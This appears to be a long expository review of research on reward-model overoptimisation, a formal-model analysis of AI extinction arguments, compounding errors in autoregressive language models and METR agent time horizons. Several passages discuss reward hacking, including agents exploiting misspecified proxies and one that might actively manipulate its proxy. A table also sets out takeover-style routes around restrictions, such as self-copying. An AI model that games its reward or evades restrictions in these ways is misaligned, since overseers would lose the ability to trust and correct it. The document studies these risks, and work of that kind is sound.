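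Even a very small error in the proxy can change which policy is best. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches its real goal earns a large reward but must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little. If the proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate state, the agent earns more on average under the proxy by staying there forever. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a capable agent with a fixed, misspecified objective provably tends to end in catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents harm and produces valuable outcomes.

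### Measuring overoptimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiments that most later work refers to. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

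They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the curves that fitted were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

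where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). By twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

The bell-curve model predicts almost the same curve, but without the β term. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n−1)/n, and the highest of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 log n), so expected true value should be nearly linear in d. The β term measures how far the real reward models depart from the bell-curve model, and it was smaller for larger proxies. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this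 may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" derives the bell-curve formula and points out that the fall in gold score contradicts it. The paper suggests that optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, and the proxy would then keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view. They found light tails in the open reward models they tested, which should prevent any decline if errors are independent of true value, so they suspect that the two are not independent. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. The evidence favours dependence, but nobody has measured both tail weight and dependence in the same reward models.

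The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

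Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve. If σ is now the standard deviation of those rewards, K the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then no method can gain more than

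σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Allowing more divergence than the data can support therefore brings no further benefit, and the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The first two are too close to tell apart, but √(log M) fit the larger proxies better.

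This simple model predicts the height of the peak surprisingly well, but neither it nor the bell-curve model with independent error predicts the decline that follows. The proxy constructed in the proof gives each response its correct average reward given the data, so a policy that optimises this proxy achieves, on average, the reward the proxy predicts. True value would then level off at high divergence instead of falling. Real proxies are not correct in this way, and the test concerns only the best point on each curve.

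Other recent work focuses on the highest-scoring responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute overoptimisation to reward models that can't tell excellent responses from very good ones. They report that scoring responses against written rubrics designed to separate the best ones substantially reduces the problem. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) trains models for best-of-n use by estimating the top of the reward distribution from a few samples. It assumes the distribution has a bell-curve tail and leaves other tail shapes and all-or-nothing rewards to future work.

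The heavy-tailed case is still mostly hypothetical for language models. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a penalty meant to prevent catastrophic Goodhart by replacing KL with a different measure of divergence. Widely used open reward models often appear to have light tails on familiar prompts, so the paper adds heavy tails artificially in its experiments. The results can show whether the new penalty works when tails are heavy, but not how often heavy tails occur.

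None of these experiments directly tests the most worrying case, an agent that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues expected their curves not to cover such agents, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they advised caution in extrapolating to stronger models. Their gold model also leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want.

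### What a model must contain to test an argument

Some people argue from Goodhart's law that a powerful enough AI agent would destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any goal. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need in order to test this claim. They take no position on whether it is true.

In *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?*, Kovarik and Mattsson (2024) explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and points it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. Alice and Bob decide to test this with a model. Kovarik and Mattsson point out that the model could have a flat Earth, two dimensions and no gravity, but it must represent the rocket's direction, allow the Moon to move, and keep track of how long the rocket takes. A model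 with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other ways. Even a model with all these features may not be good enough, since whether the rocket hits also depends on how wide the Moon is.

Kovarik and colleagues then apply the method to an argument for extinction, and derive a necessary feature from each step.

| Step in the argument | What a model must therefore contain |
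|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Things like "human" and "harm" that are not built in as basic elements |
| A misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings in which almost anything can be altered or taken apart |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
| Restrictions on a powerful agent will fail | At least one way round them: other agents that respond flexibly, the ability to make copies of itself, restrictions that are part of the surroundings, or possibilities that the designer didn't know about |

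They add that the modeller must at least have tried to be accurate, and that a rigorous argument also requires a model that experts can solve. These conditions exclude many familiar environments. A model in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying values, and the objects in most virtual worlds can't be taken apart. Kovarik and Mattsson go further and say that basically all the formal models historically used in AI are uninformative for this purpose.

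The test can be applied to a serious example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The model represents competition for resources, but it describes the world directly in terms of the attributes people value, so it can't be used to test whether those values are hard to specify. The test also applies to smaller claims. For example, the bell-curve model can't support the claim that heavy optimisation of a proxy is safe because errors average out, since that claim depends on the tail of the error and on independence, and the model assumes both.

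Each required feature makes a model harder to solve. *Extinction Risks from AI* therefore concludes that a model with all of them may be too complex to analyse rigorously. Experiments might not help either, since they could require building the systems that people are worried about. If so, the risk could be real even though existing scientific methods can't detect it.

Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion is a conjecture, because they have not proved that every model with the required features is unsolvable. They also note that their version of the claim concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, and that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. As with Galileo's projectile, splitting it would work only if the parts don't alter one another's effects.

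## Errors that compound over many steps: independence and recovery

Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, including the model's own mistakes. In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a debate at New York University that these models are doomed because every extra token is another chance to go wrong. Other researchers have since applied the same reasoning to AI agents, counting the steps of a task instead of tokens.

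### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictured all possible texts as a tree, with the correct answers as some of its branches. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the correct branches. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called this compounding of errors "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In 2023 posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce the chance of error per token but denied that it can remove the problem. He was still calling auto-regressive LLMs doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

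The formula assumes that errors are independent, so every step fails with the same probability e regardless of what happened before it. It also assumes that errors are permanent, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong no matter what follows. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview.

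Whether errors are permanent depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 112. No, 102." If a correct answer may contain a corrected slip, writing 112 did not rule out a correct answer, and e covers only fatal errors, which do. Fatal errors are permanent by definition, but nobody can estimate e by counting all the mistakes a model makes. If e covers every slip, people can count them, but it is not obvious that every slip is permanent. The argument looks strongest to someone who estimates e by counting every slip but still assumes that errors are permanent, which is true by definition only of fatal errors.

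*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post that disagrees with LeCun, quotes a better argument that errors are permanent, from a commenter called Razied who defends LeCun. In Razied's example, a model writing about a chess game says that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain mistakes of this kind, so the model has no examples of how to continue from one. It treats the capture as real, and its next moves make even less sense. Researchers who train agents to copy an expert face the same problem. The expert rarely gets into trouble, so recordings of the expert contain few examples of how to get out of it. Razied thought a model would need an impossibly large collection of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, to learn to recover.

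But Razied blamed training by pure imitation rather than token-by-token generation. On this account, a model that also learned from the results of its own attempts could recover from errors while remaining autoregressive. Another commenter answered that recovery already happens. When models reason in writing before they answer, they sometimes write a wrong result and then correct it, so the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that no error can be repaired, though it doesn't show how often models repair their errors.

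### Repairing some errors or all of them

Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps but immediately catches and repairs nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a permanent error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to about 90%. Over 10,000 steps, however, that chance is only about 0.005%. Repairing nine in ten errors makes the chance of success fall ten times more slowly, but it still approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

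The result is different if the agent can eventually repair every error. Miranda (2026) proposes such a model in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability e, and an agent that is off track gets back on with probability r. In the long run, the agent is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 1% and r = 10%, this is 91%, whether the agent has taken a hundred steps or a million.

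LeCun's formula is the case where r is exactly zero. As with crowding in Volterra's predator-prey model, any positive r changes the long-run prediction, but a very small r makes little difference for a long time. If r is 0.01%, the agent is on track 37% of the time after 100 steps, as the formula predicts, and only 1% of the time in the long run.

Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether the errors are recoverable in practice. If a model that allows recovery fits the data better, Miranda argues, LeCun's is "false as a model of the system we actually run". Miranda suggests measuring how success falls with length when a verifier, such as the Lean proof checker, rejects a language model's invalid steps and the language model tries again. The post reports no results from this test.

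LeCun has not always put his view as absolutely as he does in his slides. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes by a listener, says that adding a planner or written reasoning to a language model could solve the problem, though it is unclear from the notes whether LeCun said this himself. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that many future systems would plan their answers before writing them, but that their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Today's reasoning models fit only half of this description, because they work on an answer before giving it but also write that working one token at a time.

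### Voting and shared errors

An agent can also reduce errors by attempting each step several times and taking a vote. If three independent attempts are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong on only about 0.03% of steps. Even if the vote fails every time this happens, the agent completes 100 steps 97% of the time.

This calculation still treats an error that survives the vote as permanent. It also makes a new assumption, that the three attempts err independently of one another. Three copies of one model that read the same ambiguous instruction may all misread it in the same way. To see how much this matters, keep each attempt's error rate at 1%, but suppose that a common cause produces some of the errors and affects every attempt at once. The chance of completing 100 steps is then:

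| Share of errors with a common cause | One attempt per step | Three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

Even when attempts share only a tenth of their errors, those shared errors cause most of the failures that remain after a majority vote among three attempts, and adding more attempts hardly helps. Voting also fails on steps that are too hard for the model. If the model gets a step right half the time, the majority of three attempts is also right half the time.

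Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, note that majority voting drives the error rate to zero exponentially fast as agents are added, provided the agents are slightly better than chance and err independently. Their own theory covers more complicated networks, in which agents propose and check different parts of a solution, but the only failures it includes are abstentions, timeouts and lost messages. It leaves out agents that are confidently wrong and failures that several agents share, and the table suggests how much such failures could matter.

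Dependence between the steps of one attempt has a different effect from dependence between attempts. For a given average error rate, mistakes that cluster in time make a flawless run more likely, while mistakes that several attempts share make voting less useful. Suppose an agent averages one mistake per 100 steps, but its mistakes come in bursts of ten. There is then about one burst per 1,000 steps, so about 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistakes.

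### The same formula with the opposite moral

Razied complained that halving a model's error rate, which would be a remarkable achievement, merely doubles the length of text it can write coherently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and find it encouraging. Let p be the accuracy per step, 1 − e. The number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s satisfies pᴴ = s, so

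H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes feasible tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Doubling the 69 steps in the first row requires raising accuracy by half a percentage point, and the next doubling takes only a quarter of a point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress appear to be slowing while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. They note that this would fit the steady doubling that the research organisation METR had found in the length of software tasks that agents complete half the time.

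LeCun uses the same equation as Sinha and colleagues to answer a different question. He holds e fixed and lets the task grow, so the chance of success approaches zero. Sinha and colleagues fix the required success rate and let accuracy improve, so the task can grow without limit. The equation doesn't determine how far accuracy will improve, and LeCun had already granted that training lowers e. The table's last column does support his caution, though, because an agent that has to succeed 99% of the time can take only about 1/69 as many steps as one that has to succeed half the time.

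### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues assumed independent, permanent errors only for this calculation. Their experiments tested how models behave over many steps when the task itself is easy. They gave each language model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

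They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.Қwen3-32B's accuracy must have averaged less than about 95.5% per turn over those 15 turns, so accuracy on the first turn was a poor guide to accuracy on later ones.

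When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a number and adding two numbers separately, the models stayed nearly perfect at each over many turns. Most of the errors came from keeping track of the total while also looking up numbers.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The conversation might have become too long for them, or their earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

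Both explanations were right for the smaller models. With an error-free history, their accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to the history. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake, much as Razied had described.

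Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake. The fall in flawless runs must have come from the models' first mistakes. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which an agent can make a mistake and still succeed if it recovers, because the mistake makes further ones more likely during the recovery.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at a task rather than to produce likely continuations. The researchers also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. Models that didn't reason also did better when they saw only the most recent turns, which gives the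 second explanation some support. But a model can resist self-conditioning without correcting its earlier mistakes. The accuracy measure counts whether the model added the latest number correctly, so a model can score well while carrying an old mistake forward.

Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. To repair nine in ten of its errors, as in the earlier calculation, an agent therefore needs a reliable way to check its work, and repeating the task may not be reliable enough.

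Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not manage more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100. The other reasoning models of 2025 differed widely:

| Model | Longest list | Error rate per addition that the formula implies |
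|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates in the last column would produce 80% success if errors were independent and permanent. On a test of single additions, all four models would score between 99.8% and 99.99%, and few people would notice the difference.

The comparison between V3 and R1 is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument. R1 writes far more tokens than V3 on the same problem, because it writes out its reasoning as well as the answer. If each token carried the same independent risk of a permanent error, the extra tokens could only make R1 less accurate, but R1 is more accurate. The gain may not come from repairing errors, since writing down intermediate totals also makes each addition easier. Under either explanation, e can't be a fixed property of a model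 that one multiplies by the length of its output.

Adding up a list is much simpler than most of what agents do. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed runs, annotated by other researchers, from three more realistic tests of agents. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They warn that judging which steps were correct is subjective in such tasks.

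### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Earlier experiments had found that the best language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used language models to solve it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

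They didn't use a better model. Most of the work was done by gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the right answer with probability

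1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99.9%, which is roughly what Meyerson and colleagues found for responses of normal length. Without voting, the chance of getting all the moves right is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each additional vote in the required lead allows roughly a thousand times as many moves, so the computation needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. Meyerson and colleagues estimated p on a sample of moves, calculated that a lead of three would be enough, and then ran the whole puzzle.

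LeCun told Fridman that generating many answers and choosing the best is "incredibly wasteful", and he was right about complete answers. At 99% accuracy per step, getting one correct 1,000-step answer takes about 23,000 complete samples on average. Taking a majority vote among three attempts at each step makes the whole sequence correct about 74% of the time, with only three times the computation of a single answer. Meyerson and colleagues prove a similar result for their own voting rule, in which the computation required rises exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers.

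The vote also depended on the attempts not making the same errors. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because at one error per thousand moves each run would contain only about ten errors. In the full puzzle, some moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that long or badly formatted responses often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong, so MAKER discarded them instead of repairing them. This barely changed the average error rate but clearly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

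Sinha and colleagues had less success with voting. They had a Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters answer each turn repeatedly, using as much text in total as written reasoning would, and the majority answer was only slightly better than a single one. Voting can't correct errors that the attempts share, or turns on which the model is more likely to give a particular wrong total than the right one, however many votes are taken. Either would explain the result.

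Several features of the puzzle made MAKER's success possible. The researchers knew a complete strategy and put it into every prompt, so no call had to plan anything. Each call otherwise needed only the position of the disks and the previous move, so the model never read a long record of its own mistakes. The strategy allows only one right move at each point, and the system could count votes by checking whether answers matched exactly. The moves were also much alike, and their error rate stayed stable as the number of disks increased. The researchers could measure that rate in advance because they knew the right answers.

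A software project has few of these features. Two good programs seldom match word for word, and a decision made on the first day may not turn out to be wrong until weeks later. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight, and that it is still unknown which important problems people can break into steps this small. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also chose how to divide the problem.

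### Which assumption failed, and where the formula still works

Errors were not independent in the models that kept a running sum without reasoning. Their error rate rose as the conversation grew and rose further after they made mistakes. A prediction from LeCun's formula based on their first-turn accuracy would have been too optimistic, whereas the usual complaint is that the formula is too pessimistic.

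The assumption that errors are permanent did not hold for MAKER, because a wrong answer from one call did no damage as long as the other calls outvoted it. But MAKER did rely on separate attempts at the same move erring almost independently. LeCun's formula doesn't need this assumption, because it covers only one attempt at each step. MAKER's success shows that a token-by-token model can be part of a very reliable system. LeCun had asked for models that don't work token by token, though he could argue that calling a model millions of times and counting votes is the major redesign he wanted.

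Reasoning models are harder to classify. They can correct a mistake before they give an answer, so their errors are not always permanent. The Qwen3 reasoning models also kept a steadier error rate after earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' results don't separate the benefit of correcting mistakes from the benefit of making fewer of them.

The formula still predicts well when steps are alike, the error rate is stable, and e includes only the errors that get past every check. Meyerson and colleagues used it this way when they chose a lead of three votes. They replaced the accuracy of one call with the accuracy of a vote and raised it to the power of the number of moves. The formula also gives a reasonable first estimate for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If an agent makes 1,000 payments and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account,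 it has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake, however good it is at noticing mistakes afterwards.

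## Whether AI agents have a half-life: differences between tasks left out

A software project doesn't divide into equal steps as a running sum does, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with this length, as a radioactive atom's chance of surviving falls with time. Each agent would then have a half-life, and LeCun's formula would hold with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord withdrew the proposal nine months later, but the evidence that persuaded him may reflect differences between tasks rather than anything that happens within them.

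### The 50% time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks to measure it, mostly in software and machine learning. In one task, which takes a person three seconds, the agent picks out which of four file names is a shell script. In another, which takes eight hours, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

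They timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates instead. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A research note by Alexander Barry for METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of 50% horizons.

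Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best agents' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

Ord wondered why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one. A sixteen-hour task would seem to be just one eight-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answered with the simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord supposed that an agent's hazard rate stays the same for every minute of human time in the task. Its chance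 of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

and halves with every added horizon length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

As with LeCun's formula, the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the measurements. He also drew his curve over METR's graphs for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

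Ord claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant, and said nobody knew whether this would hold for other sets of tasks. He had compared the curves by eye and asked for a proper statistical test. He also pointed out that the model didn't fit people, who completed half of the tasks that took about an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.) People might be better than agents at correcting mistakes, or the graph might mix people of different ability.

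A footnote to the essay raises the same possibility for tasks. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if the hazard is constant within each task.

### Hamilton's revision and what depends on it

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number than Ord's:

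p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If the shape k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear trend. Hamilton concluded that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger in people.

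The human figure fits some observations that Ord's model does not. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it implies 22% success at twelve hours, which agrees with METR's graph. It also implies about 94% success on a ten-second task, whereas Ord's constant hazard implies 99.9%. On METR's tasks of up to 30 seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%).

Ord accepted the correction within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote, "Contrary to my earlier hypothesis, AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate." He was convinced because k was below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

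The change matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For an agent with a horizon of five hours, the curves give:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 87% | 77% | 83% |
| Success on a 5-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | about 4 minutes | about 15 seconds | about 3 minutes |

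Someone who needs 99% reliability could give this agent four-minute tasks if Ord's constant-hazard model is right, but hardly any tasks if the Weibull curve is right. If every horizon keeps doubling every seven months and the curves keep their shapes, the agent's successors would reach 99% reliability on five-hour tasks in about three and a half years under the constant-hazard model, and in about six years under the Weibull curve.

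The last two columns agree at twenty hours but differ twelvefold in the 99% horizon. With his fitted curves, Ord put the difference at about twentyfold and admitted that the data don't show which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

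### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The falling hazard that convinced Ord can appear in the average even if the hazard doesn't fall within any task. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and that the hazard within each task is constant. Someone who doesn't know which tasks are hard sees only the average success rate, which is 72% for one-hour tasks, 56% for two-hour tasks and 37% for five-hour tasks. The middle column below gives the hourly chance of failure implied by this average curve. The right-hand column uses the same horizons, but with a hazard that rises within every task (k = 1.5).

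| Hour of the task | Constant hazard within each task | Rising hazard within each task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 26% |
| Second | 22% | 27% |
| Third | 16% | 15% |
| Fourth | 12% | 8% |
| Fifth | 10% | 7% |

The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are several hours long, so its successes on long tasks are mostly on easy ones. This is why, in both cases, it seems to become more reliable as it goes on. With only two groups, the right-hand column would eventually start to rise again, but a smoother spread of difficulty can keep the apparent hazard falling indefinitely.

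*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) calculates how much differences between tasks can lower the shape of the average curve. Zhao models a task's difficulty as a constant multiplier on its hazard. With the right spread of difficulty, the average can be exactly the same Weibull curve, with k = 0.6, whether the tasks each have a shape of 0.6, 1 or 2. The shape of the average curve is only a lower bound on the shape within tasks. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to the average and got k = 0.53, below the values Hamilton found for the best agents.

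The same holds for METR's curve. The shape within tasks can be anything from β upwards, so a curve with β below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise. Only a β above 1 rules out a constant or falling hazard. This is a problem of identification, so even if METR added enough tasks to know the curve perfectly, it would not learn which explanation is right.

Ord replaced a simple model with a more flexible one that fitted better, as defenders of de-idealisation recommend. But the added parameter, k, may reflect an omitted factor unrelated to how an agent works through a task. Sommerfeld's correction to Bohr's model of the atom also improved the fit, although the model was still wrong about how the electron behaved.

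### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the average curve lacks. If a task has a constant hazard λ, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that a single run would succeed if the task were twice as long. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds on average across any mix of easy and hard tasks.

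If the hazard rises within tasks, doubling the length more than doubles the accumulated risk, so succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task less than twice as long. The equivalent length is 2^(1/k) times the original, which is 1.4 times when k is 2 and 3.2 times when k is 0.6. In the two-group example with constant hazards, two runs at a one-hour task both succeed 56% of the time, the same rate as single runs at two-hour tasks. In the example with rising hazards, two such runs both succeed 60% of the time, the same rate as single runs at tasks of about 95 minutes.

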